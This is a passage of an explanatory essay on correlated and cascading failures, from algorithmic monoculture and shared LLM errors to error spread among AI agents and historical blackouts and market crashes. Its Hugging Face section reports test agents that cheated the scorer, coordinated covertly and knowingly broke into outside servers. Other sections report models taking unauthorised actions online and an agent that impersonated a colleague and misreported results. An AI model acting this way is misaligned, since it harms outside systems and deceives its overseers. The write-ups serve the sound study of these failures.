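*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a monoculture can do harm even if nothing malfunctions. In its model, as summarised in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), two firms take turns, in random order, hiring one person each from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own method or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate. Under some conditions, each firm does better with the shared algorithm whatever the other firm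 does, yet the two firms together hire weaker candidates than if both had used their own methods.

For example, suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to a firm, which can rank them with its own method or with the shared algorithm. Both make random errors. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking half as likely with the firm's own method, and 0.46 times as likely with the shared algorithm. As a result, the best candidate comes first 57% of the time with the firm's own method and 60% of the time with the shared algorithm. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

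| | Other firm uses its own method | Other firm uses the shared algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own method | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the shared algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

In each column the bottom figure is larger, so both firms choose the shared algorithm and get 1.236 each, less than the 1.241 each would have got if both had kept their own methods. The loss comes from the second firm to hire, which takes the next name on a shared list that may already be wrong. If it used its own list, it would make a fresh judgement, and the chance that the best candidate ends up without a job would fall from 12.7% to 11.6%.

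The loss in this example is under half a percent, and Hedden and Raghavan agree that the effect is modest. They cite a more general result that letting firms choose freely loses at most half of the best achievable total, and usually much less. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) similarly concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models. These results concern the average quality of decisions, so they are little help in assessing a rare fault that hits everyone on the same day, as in the ten-firm arithmetic.

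### How often different models make the same mistake

Using several suppliers is an obvious defence against monoculture, but it helps less if their models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. In one set, 71 models answered about 14,000 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. In a harder set, 349 models answered questions that mostly had ten options, and the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

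Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although nobody had announced a connection between them.

Kim and colleagues had 20 models score 60 real CVs for 30 jobs, and simulated firms that interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75^20) would get no interview from any of them. When the firms used a random mixture of models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, so not all of the gap between 0.3% and 20% is a fault. If every firm used the same model and job description, 75% would get no interview, because every firm would pick the same quarter.

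However, diversity was not always best for the firms. When the simulation accounted for who got hired, firms did worst if they all shared one randomly chosen model. Among the arrangements that used AI, they did best with the latest model from each AI company. These models' errors were more alike than those of a random mixture, but their greater accuracy outweighed that similarity. The newest models in the simulation date from late 2024.

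*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that when several got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, and the best single model got 90.5%. The comparison with the best model is a little unfair to voting, since nobody knows beforehand which model that will be. Still, a vote can't correct an error that most of the models share. Shared errors also affect the common practice of using one model to grade another. Kim and colleagues found that the grader accepted wrong answers when it would have made the same mistake itself, so it overrated models less accurate than itself.

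Models can agree without sharing a fault. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions on which all 37 of its models were marked wrong. All 37 chose the same option on one question, and 36 of them did on six more. Some of this agreement arose because the test was flawed, so the models may have been right in those cases.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) raise a more general objection in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, notable because Garg also worked on the 2025 measurements. Two models may both fail on a question simply because it is hard. Suppose two models are each right 60% of the time. If all questions were equally hard and the models' errors were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, of the time. But if half the questions are easy, with a 95% success rate, and half are hard, with a 25% rate, the figure rises to about 77%, even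 though the models' errors are still independent within each group.

When Jo and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty, most of the excess agreement in the 71-model data vanished, and some of it became slightly negative. This result is inconclusive because they had to infer difficulty from how many models failed each question, so a weakness shared by all the models would make the affected questions look hard. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the similarity among them disappeared, and it returned as they added other companies' models for comparison. In the larger dataset, which includes many openly available models, the models formed two clusters that seemed to reflect who had built them rather than what they were good at. Jo and colleagues conclude that some monoculture exists in the larger dataset but reach no conclusion about the 71-model data. They also prove that a sufficiently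 flexible account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement.

When two models fail on the same question, they may share a blind spot, or the question may just be hard. The same ambiguity arose with storms and power lines. It may not matter much to someone choosing a back-up model, because the back-up is useless on that question either way. It does matter for the remedy, because a more varied set of suppliers can remove a shared blind spot but can't make a hard question easy.

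Similarity in one respect does not imply similarity in others. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that AI assistants have made programmers' code more alike in style, while their approaches to problems remain varied. One stylistic similarity is the number 42, which has spread widely as the arbitrary starting value for random number generators. Such similarity need not be harmful, but in competitions where the entries were more alike, the scores as a group fell further when the organisers switched to unseen data.

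### The case for sharing

Hedden and Raghavan argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, the number of people without one is fixed too, however firms rank applicants. A shared algorithm changes who those people are. This is their reply to critics of monoculture, who often fear that one algorithm will shut the same people out everywhere. A shared algorithm also makes discrimination easier to find, since the outcomes depend on a single ranking that an auditor can examine. With ten algorithms, the outcomes also depend on how the ten interact and on which firm hires first.

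They add that a shared system could itself contain diversity. In their simulations, 1,000 candidates competed for jobs, and every firm's estimate of a candidate had its own random error. Averaging all the estimates into one shared score produced the best hires. Separate estimates did almost as well, and a single ordinary algorithm did worst. But the errors in these simulations were independent. The Colombian experiment used a vote rather than an average, but it suggests that pooling real language models can help much less.

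The objection that Hedden and Raghavan take most seriously concerns learning over time. Suppose people repeatedly choose whichever of two options has the better record so far, and share all their results. If the better option does badly early on by chance, everyone may abandon it, and then nobody collects the evidence that would show it is better. Groups that keep separate records are less likely to all make this mistake. In the simulations, society identified the better option less often when everyone shared information. This resembles Lorenz's butterfly more than most harms of monoculture do, because a few chance results at the start can decide what everybody does later.

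A shared model may also fail less often, because its developer can afford more testing than ten small firms could. Suppose it fails on 0.1% of days, while each firm's own model would fail on 1%. Sharing then cuts the expected number of firms affected by a failure each day from 0.1 to 0.01. Separate models are still better if a simultaneous failure at all ten firms does more than a hundred times as much damage as a failure at one. That seems unlikely for a hiring tool or a writing assistant, but it seems much more plausible for payments or emergency calls, where the firms serve as each other's back-up.

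A shared model can also be repaired quickly. OpenAI reduced the flattery for all of ChatGPT's users within hours by editing one system prompt, and it replaced the model in about a day. If thousands of companies had each run their own copy, some would probably have kept the faulty version for months. A repair can spread as fast as the fault did, but only if the affected systems can still receive it. After the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update in July 2024, many of the computers that received it could no longer start up properly to get the correction.

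## How errors spread between AI agents

Organisations increasingly split a task between several agents that read one another's messages. Whatever one agent writes becomes part of the next agent's prompt, so a wrong figure or a false assumption can pass from agent to agent. This is a cascade in the strict sense, unlike a faulty model update, which can harm millions of people without spreading from one person to the next. In 2026, several research groups tried to describe these cascades with the mathematics of epidemics.

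### An epidemic model of agents

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats a group of agents as a network in which one false claim can spread. In each round, every agent reads the messages of the agents linked to it. Each message from an agent that holds the claim leads the reader to adopt it with probability β. An agent that holds the claim drops it with probability δ, for instance after checking a source.

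Let s_i be the probability that agent i holds the claim. Agent i avoids picking it up from agent j with probability 1 − β·s_j, and avoids picking it up from anyone with the product of these terms. After one round, therefore,

new s_i = (1 − δ)·s_i + (1 − s_i)·[1 − ∏(1 − β·s_j)],

where the product covers every agent j whose messages agent i reads. The first part is the chance that the agent already held the claim and kept it, and the second is the chance that it has just adopted it.

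While the claim is rare, the square bracket is almost exactly β times the sum of the s_j, so each round multiplies the claim's presence by a growth factor of about 1 − δ + β·ρ(A). A is a table of who reads whom, and ρ(A) is its largest eigenvalue, the factor by which copies of a message would multiply each round if every agent forwarded everything it received. When five agents all read each other, each copy produces four in the next round, so ρ(A) is 4. When four workers exchange messages only with a manager, a copy at the manager produces four, but each of those produces only one, back at the manager. The copies quadruple every two rounds, so ρ(A) is 2. The claim grows at first if the growth factor is above 1, that is, if β·ρ(A) exceeds δ.

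Xie and colleagues' experiments with five fully connected agents gave β = 0.37 for the probability that an agent adopts the claim from another agent in a round, and δ = 0.025 for the probability that an agent holding the claim drops it. Suppose one agent starts with the claim, so coverage is 20%. After one round, that agent still holds it with probability 0.975 and each of the others has adopted it with probability 0.37, so average coverage is (0.975 + 4 × 0.37)/5, or 49%. In the second round, an agent without the claim can adopt it from the original agent or from the three others. The probability that it does not adopt the claim is (1 − 0.37 × 0.975) × (1 − 0.37 × 0.37)³, or about 0.41, so 59% of such agents adopt it and coverage rises to 78%.

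The early-growth formula multiplies coverage by 2.455 each round. This is correct for the first round but gives an impossible 121% for the second. The formula assumes that few agents hold the claim, which stops being true almost immediately in a group of five.

### Where the growth criterion misleads

In a one-way chain, each agent passes its work to the next and nothing comes back, so copies of an error cannot keep multiplying and ρ(A) is zero. The criterion therefore predicts no growth, yet the measured final coverage in a chain of five agents was 92%. This is possible because the eigenvalue describes growth that can continue indefinitely, which requires a loop, while an error can spread through a chain by visiting each agent once. The fitted β was 0.92 and δ was 0.005, so nearly every handover succeeded and agents hardly ever dropped what they had received. A ρ(A) of zero therefore does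 not assure a company that errors won't spread through agents it runs as an assembly line.

To fit β and δ, Xie and colleagues planted a random, meaningless codeword and counted the agents whose output contained that exact string. A codeword can't be true or false, so no agent had any reason to dispute it. β therefore measures the rate of copying, and δ is very weak evidence of how often agents correct a false belief.

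Another of their experiments comes closer to a real mistake. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a moved data source into one agent's instructions, in six widely used agent frameworks. They did not count agents that explicitly rejected the notice. Every agent ended up using it in five frameworks, and 89% did in the sixth, even though the groups included reviewers. In the two frameworks organised around a manager, a notice that started with the manager reached every agent, while one that started with a worker reached only 10% of agents in one framework and 16% in the other.

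Planting an error in a model's standing instructions is a severe test, because models generally treat those instructions as authoritative. In almost every setting, a bare false claim that arrived in an ordinary message seldom reached the final product. How far an error spreads probably depends at least as much on how it enters as on the shape of the network.

### Filtering messages between agents

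Xie and colleagues also built a filter that sits between the agents without changing how they are connected. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It passes claims that follow from the record and returns those that contradict it to the sender, with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite. Depending on the setting, the filter either labels the remaining claims as uncertain or checks them against outside sources.

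They tested it with planted false claims, many of them worded to sound legitimate. The table gives averages over three frameworks.

| Method | Final product free of the claim | Free of the claim and usable | Tokens per usable product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,700 |
| Filter, fastest setting | 89% | 88% | 21,200 |
| Filter, balanced setting | 93% | 91% | 30,800 |
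| Filter, strictest setting | 94% | 93% | 57,600 |

The fastest setting did worse than average on one framework, where it kept only 58% of products clean. Blocking was essential. When the filter checked claims but didn't block any, only 3% of products stayed clean, compared with 2% with no defence.

These runs show another weakness in the growth criterion. In one network with a manager, the fastest setting cut β from 0.42 to 0.07 and final coverage from 80% to 18%. Yet β·ρ(A) still exceeded δ by 0.12, so the criterion predicted growth both with and without the filter. Growth of 12% a round is too slow to matter in a short task. When agents exchange only a few messages, operators can learn more from the size of the margin than from its sign. Xie and colleagues call the criterion a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

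The filter checked doubtful claims using a knowledge base the researchers built. A real deployment may have no comparable knowledge base that covers the mistakes its own agents make.

### More links bring more checking and more exposure

Cutting links between agents can limit a cascade, but it also makes it harder for agents to catch each other's mistakes. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) calculates both effects together. In its example, each of 32 agents is right 65% of the time when working alone. To be right 90% of the time by taking a majority vote of its own answer and its neighbours' answers, an agent needs 16 neighbours.

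More neighbours also mean more agents that an error can reach. For an error that passes between agents, the reproduction number is

R = q·τ·k,

where k is the number of neighbours, τ is the average number of times an agent exposes each neighbour to the error before correcting it, and q is the chance that an exposed agent adopts it. With τ at 0.12 and q at one third, 16 neighbours give an R of 0.64, and R reaches 1 at 25 neighbours. Anything from 16 to 24 neighbours is therefore accurate enough and keeps errors from multiplying. If q is two thirds, R is already 1.28 at 16 neighbours, and no network meets both requirements.

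The voting part of this calculation assumes that agents make errors independently. But even different models often make the same errors, and copies of a single model presumably share more of them. Real agents would therefore need more than 16 neighbours to reach the same accuracy, if they could reach it at all, and the safe range would be narrower.

Niu and colleagues also ran an experiment with six copies of xAI's grok-4.3 model. They gave one copy a false answer to an invented question and counted how many of its neighbours accepted it. Over 36 questions, an average of 0.667 neighbours accepted the answer when the copy had two neighbours, 1.333 when it had four and 1.667 when it had five. This was one third of the neighbours in each network, so the increase came entirely from exposing more of them.

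The constant third follows from the reliability figures stated in the prompt. The false report was rated 80% reliable, and two of the six agents had a private source rated lower. Grok-4.3 followed the stated figures in all 420 decisions, so the experiment does not show how readily it believes a mistake in ordinary use. In the 12 cases that ran to the end, the error reached 20% of the other agents when agents had two neighbours and 33% when they had four or five.

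The result changes if each sender has a fixed amount of communication to divide among its neighbours. With a total of b exposures, each neighbour receives b/k, so R = q·(b/k)·k = q·b and the number of neighbours cancels out. Outbreak size can still vary with the number of links, which moved the chance of a large outbreak between 16% and 28% in simulations that held R at 1.2. Agents that post to a shared conversation are probably closer to the case without a fixed total, since an additional reader requires no extra work from the sender, while a manager that hands each piece of work to a single worker is closer to the fixed-total case.

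### Committees that drift apart

Small changes in wording or formatting can lead a group of agents to a different decision, even when no agent has said anything false. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) had committees of five agents debate a policy question for 20 rounds and choose one of three options. They removed all randomness by running the small open model Qwen2.5-7B on one graphics chip with fixed settings, and exact reruns matched completely. But when they reworded or reformatted the scenario without changing any fact or option, the debates diverged, and in many of the 12 scenarios the final decision changed too.

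A single model is also sensitive to wording, so a committee's sensitivity may come from its members rather than from debate. Shimao and colleagues tested this by having the same agents vote once without debating. Decisions often varied less than after debate, especially in the scenarios where the debating committees had been most sensitive. Debate therefore seems to amplify an existing sensitivity, though not in every scenario.

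They also repeated identical runs at temperature zero on commercial services to measure how fast committees diverge. The table gives the equivalent of a Lyapunov exponent for the average gap between the committees' preferences in a health policy scenario.

| Committee | Exponent per round | Rounds for the gap to double |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no assigned roles | 0.0221 | 31 |
| One model, assigned roles | 0.0541 | 13 |
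| Mixed models, no assigned roles | 0.0947 | 7 |
| Mixed models, assigned roles | 0.0519 | 13 |

Mixing models and assigning roles each made the committee less stable, but doing both was no worse than assigning roles alone. All four rates are slow compared with the logistic map, where the gap doubles at every step. Over the 17 rounds measured, they correspond to growth by a factor of about 1.5 to 5. The commercial services may also add new noise in every round, so the rates do not isolate the growth of a small initial difference. Shimao and colleagues treat them as practical measures of instability and do not claim to have proved chaos.

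Part of the cause seems to be that agents keep rereading old arguments. When each agent saw only the last three arguments instead of the last 15, the exponent fell in all four scenarios tested. Removing the instructions of the chair, whose role was to draw the debate together, also lowered the exponent, most clearly in two of five scenarios.

In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (November 2026), Shimao and Khern-am-nuai, two of the same researchers, looked for the point at which such a debate splits. They replayed parts of a committee's debate and nudged the model's internal state at chosen tokens. The text changed within the next ten tokens in 604 of 5,120 trials where the token margin was small, and in none of the 2,560 where it was large. Some of the nudges were enormous, but the difference remains without the two largest sizes, with changes in 142 of 3,840 small-margin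 trials and none of 1,920 large-margin trials.

Shimao and Khern-am-nuai followed 15 of the altered debates to the end. The wording stayed different in all 15, and the final decision changed in three. They caution that these figures don't measure how often such splits happen in use, because they chose the 15 debates whose text had already changed, and the nudges were stress tests that did not imitate real rounding errors. The main trials came from five points in one debate by one small model. They also ran no matching test of a single agent, so they can't show that a committee is more fragile than an agent working alone.

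### How far an error travels before it shows

Researchers who plant an error in an experiment know where it started, but in ordinary failures somebody has to trace the source, and the visible mistake may come long after the original one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) retells an example from a simulated software company. An agent needed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for some information. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

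Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems back to their first relevant error. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run. In the larger of their two collections, it took a further 67% of the run's length to show. In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contradicted the error before the failure, but in 88% of those 68, no agent responded. In one case, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

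Agents or tools detected a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. Usually the agents made a new plan based on the same false belief. Returning them to an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 runs, because in most of the others the fault was in the plan or the instructions, and the agents would have repeated it.

These percentages describe only failed runs. If an agent used the contradicting evidence in time, the run probably succeeded and so never entered the sample. The study therefore can't show that agents ignore 88% of the warnings they receive. A Claude model traced the errors, and no human checked its labels. In the cases that could be compared with an earlier human judgement, though, the model placed the error within one step of that judgement 59% of the time.

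The spread of errors between agents may be partly predictable. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly each agent in a workflow reacted to an altered input, then combined those reactions along the path that messages take. Their predictions of how much an error would change the final answer had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured changes, compared with 0.47 for a direct statistical fit. Xie and colleagues' model uses a single β, so it doesn't show these differences between agents. Yu and colleagues also used their measurements to decide which agent should receive extra reference material. Compared with workflows without such material, this raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and used 16% more tokens.

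### When checking is nobody's job

Evidence suggests that agents in a team may leave checking to each other. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested this by comparing single agents with teams of nine (a project manager and eight programmers), all running the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to find at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The data made it impossible to meet both requirements, so the agents had to choose between them.

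With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases found was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A good result from a single agent, or from a team on a different task, therefore poorly predicts how a team will behave.

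Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. In teams, each programmer worked on one part of the program. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, and less likely to try to fix harm when they found it. Across the five models, single agents had a 24-point advantage over teams. This fell to 4 points after the analysis adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered harm and attempted a repair, so these three behaviours account for 84% of the advantage. They explained much less of the gap on the news task. The sepsis figure also depends on a Claude model's labels for the behaviours. The model had access to each run's outcome when it labelled them, which may have influenced the labels.

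More communication did not reliably help. Group chats and mutual review often left the gap open, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable fix was to write down the safety requirements and make one agent responsible for the whole program, with authority to change any part of it. In the epidemic model, such an agent would raise δ, the rate at which errors disappear. All the teams used Claude models, so the fix may work differently with other models.

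### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test of hacking ability. Wijk and Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of the safety group Redwood Research examined the records at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

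Starting on 8 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on the test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. It had also made the models less likely to refuse hacking requests, so that the test would measure their full ability. Many agents received impossible tasks by mistake. These agents in particular looked for ways to cheat, and in the process discovered they could exchange messages through an internal server they all used.

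One agent set up a message board. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board in the main phase, over 90% joined the attack quickly. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but expected it to help the group.

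The agents mainly wanted to know how the test was scored. They had already worked out how to produce the required answers, but they wrongly assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating. The agent that founded the board passed this assumption on to at least one newcomer, and hundreds of agents worked on ways around a check that did not exist. This resembles the false consensus in Xie and colleagues' model, except that many agents may have drawn the same wrong conclusion from the published description of the test. It is unclear from the record whether the belief spread between agents or many copies of the same models formed it independently.

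R is just as hard to calculate for the attack. Wijk and colleagues report that many of the later participants came from new groups of agents that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July, so the board grew partly because there were more agents to join it. If the agent that founded the board had failed, another would probably have succeeded, because impossible tasks and a shared server gave thousands of agents the same motive and opportunity. According to the contents list of OpenAI's technical report, agents had already communicated in unexpected ways in May and had caused an outage in early July.

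The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took complete control of at least one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. They also entered other outside systems, including one belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. The attack dwindled on 12 July because many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of the main coordinators, and the agents had found little that helped them. Human intervention seems to have played no part. OpenAI learned of the break-in a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

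An internal team had noticed in late May that models in testing were reaching the open internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue. OpenAI had more than a week to act between that alert and the start of the July test, so tight coupling can't explain the delay. The company has since said that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

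The independent account also has limits. The investigators spent six days on site, concentrated on 7 to 13 July and had to reconstruct many of the timestamps. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though the investigators say it withheld nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Claude models also entered real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, but in these incidents the fault did not spread from agent to agent. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and on 30 July reported three incidents involving six runs, four of which affected the same organisation. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines online. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that helped run the tests knew about it. The models ran without their usual safeguards against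 hacking, which is standard in such tests.

By September, Anthropic had identified a fourth incident, in a test from the same partner. A larger scan, in which Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, found no others as serious. The misconfiguration was a latent fault, which did no harm until a model looked for its target outside the simulation. This happened in about one in 23,500 of the runs in the first review. The fault was also a common cause, because several tests shared it. Confirming that the machines were offline would have prevented all four incidents, but limiting messages between agents would not have prevented any of them.

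That check would not have helped in a fifth case, which the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model then took a series of unauthorised actions online.

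## Five earlier cascades in power, markets and software

Power grids, stock markets and cloud services have a much longer record of failure than AI agents do, and investigators have reconstructed some of their failures minute by minute. The automation in the five cases below is mostly simple. Each began with something minor or routine. Four of the failures spread, in different ways, and one hardly spread at all.

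### The August 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, the power failed across an area with about 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario. An hour earlier, at 3:05 p.m., the grid could have withstood any one of more than 800 possible failures, including the loss of the line that failed first, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

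The trouble began at about 2:14 p.m. at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, when the program that warned operators of problems on the grid stalled while processing an alarm. The main server failed at 2:41, and its software, including the stalled program, moved automatically to a back-up server, which failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main server, and at 3:08 its diagnostics showed everything running, but the alarms were still frozen. The technicians did not check with the control-room operators, who did not know they had lost their alarms.

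The silent alarm mattered because three high-voltage lines short-circuited through trees between 3:05 and 3:42 that afternoon. The first was carrying only 44% of its rated load. Its power shifted to other lines, and the second and third failed at 88% and 93% of their ratings. Lines sag when heavy loads heat them, but the Task Force blames the trees, which FirstEnergy had allowed to grow into the space under the lines. Neighbouring utilities phoned with reports of trouble, but the operators did not connect them.

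The Task Force calculated that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of customer demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:05:57 p.m. could have averted the blackout. That is about 2.4% of the 61,800 megawatts the blackout eventually affected. FirstEnergy had no automatic system for doing this, and its operators did not try to do it manually.

At 4:05:57 a line called Sammis-Star disconnected, and from then on events moved too fast for people to intervene. The relay protecting the line divided voltage by current and disconnected the line if the ratio fell too low. A short circuit lowers the ratio by reducing the voltage and raising the current, but a severe overload lowers it too. Sammis-Star was carrying 120% of its rated current, and the voltage at one end was 90.8% of normal. The ratio was therefore 0.908/1.2, or about 76% of its value at normal voltage and full rated current. This was low enough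 for the relay to disconnect the line, although there was no short circuit.

Over the next five minutes, similar relays disconnected another thirteen important lines. By 4:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. Each lost line pushed more power onto the others, which made this a true cascade. The relays on many lines also had the same weakness, and the Task Force calls them the "common mode of failure" that made the blackout spread so fast.

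The cascade stopped largely because the Northeast had separated from the rest of the eastern grid, so almost no power could surge into it from outside. Disturbances also weaken with distance, and the denser, higher-voltage networks to the south and west absorbed them. Most of New England kept its electricity because generation there roughly matched demand. Some areas had no power for four days, Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week, and estimates of the cost to the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

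FirstEnergy had some warning. Its alarm software had failed before, and staff on inspection flights in 2001 and 2002 had noted many trees and bushes that needed cutting. *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, by the industry's reliability council, NERC, lists tree contacts and operators' inability to see events among the factors this blackout shared with earlier large ones, including those of 1965 and 1996.

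### The Flash Crash of May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered, as FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reported. Two regulators investigated: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures.

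They traced the crash to one investor, who was selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) to protect a holding of shares. The contracts were worth over $4 billion, so the sale was small only compared with the market. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the investor's algorithm sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

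Trading had already been nervous all day because of economic news from Europe, according to *Crash Cart*, Chilton's (2010) statement as a CFTC commissioner. By mid-afternoon, sellers were struggling to find buyers.

The 9% rule relied on high volume meaning plenty of buyers, which isn't true when traders are quickly reselling the same contracts to one another. If 20,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the algorithm sells 1,800 in the next. If fast traders resell so often that volume doubles to 40,000, it sells 3,600, although nobody new wants to hold the contracts. The algorithm's own sales also count towards the volume. If each contract it sells changes hands m times within a minute, that leads to 0.09·m further sales in the next, so the loop could keep growing by itself only if m were above about 11. The rule could make a fall much worse, but it probably needed other traders' behaviour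 to turn a sale into a crash.

Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, spread the fall from the futures market to other venues, and Chilton says there was widespread disruption within minutes. Many participants withdrew, and some securities traded at absurd prices, according to an outline of the final official report in Finextra's *Flash in the pan?*. The futures began to recover after the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds.

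How far fast traders caused the crash is still disputed. In the official account, high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, first bought some of the contracts and then sold aggressively, which accelerated the fall. Economists who later studied the exchange's trading records concluded that these traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. The withdrawal of buyers is a different explanation from aggressive selling. Switching off a buying program leaves sellers with fewer buyers, whereas buying a contract and reselling it seconds later leaves the total amount for sale unchanged. Both happened that afternoon, and Chilton thought there was "no one culprit".

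### Knight Capital's unfinished update

Knight Capital, a large American broker, used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to stock exchanges. In 2012 it changed the program's code. Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that a technician failed to copy the new code to the eighth server and nobody checked, so that server kept some old code. The old code had once included a feature that stopped the server from sending small orders once the customer's order was complete. Knight had since moved the feature and never tested whether it still worked.

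A new service at the New York Stock Exchange exposed this latent fault. On 1 August 2012, customers' orders eligible for the service activated the old code on the eighth server, and that code could not detect when it had filled an order. Thirteen years later, an update brought old wording in Grok's prompts back into use, and it caused trouble in much the same way.

According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*, SMARS sent millions of orders into the market over 45 minutes while processing 212 small customer orders. This produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 trades for each customer order. Knight ended up with several billion dollars' worth of unwanted shares, according to City AM's *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013). Knight lost more than $460 million.

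In this failure, a single server repeated the same mistake at great speed. It wasn't a cascade, because no server had to bring down another, and it wasn't a common-cause failure, because the fault was in the one server that differed from the others. The effects reached the wider market because SMARS had direct access to the exchanges and Knight had no adequate automatic limit on what it could send. A limit on total orders would have contained the failure even if nobody understood the bug.

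Knight could have noticed the problem sooner. *Knight Capital Agrees to $12 Million Settlement for 2012 Errors* (2015) reports the SEC's finding that the firm ignored dozens of error messages before the faulty orders began. The SEC (2013) also found that Knight had not adequately reviewed whether its controls worked. Knight merged with a competitor in 2013.

### CrowdStrike's twenty-first field

CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches computers for signs of attack, and the company regularly sends it new detection rules. In February 2024, CrowdStrike introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, but the code that supplied the values for those fields provided only 20. The mismatch did no harm for five months because every rule of this type had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the software never needed to look up the missing value.

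On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules of this type, and one of them required a particular value in field 21. The software tried to read past the end of its list of 20 values and crashed. Because it runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed too. It also loads early when Windows starts, so restarting often didn't help.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes a series of checks that missed the fault. All 12 cases in the automated tests used a wildcard in the last field. The stress test used a rule that matched any value. The program that validated new rules was written on the assumption that 21 values would be available, and the software on customers' computers did not check the length of the list before reading from it. CrowdStrike had several layers of testing, but they were barely independent because the tests relied on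 the same assumption as the rules they were testing.

Past success was also misleading. According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024), earlier rules of the same type "performed as expected in production". They worked because none of them used the missing value, so more updates like them would have provided no further evidence about a rule that did.

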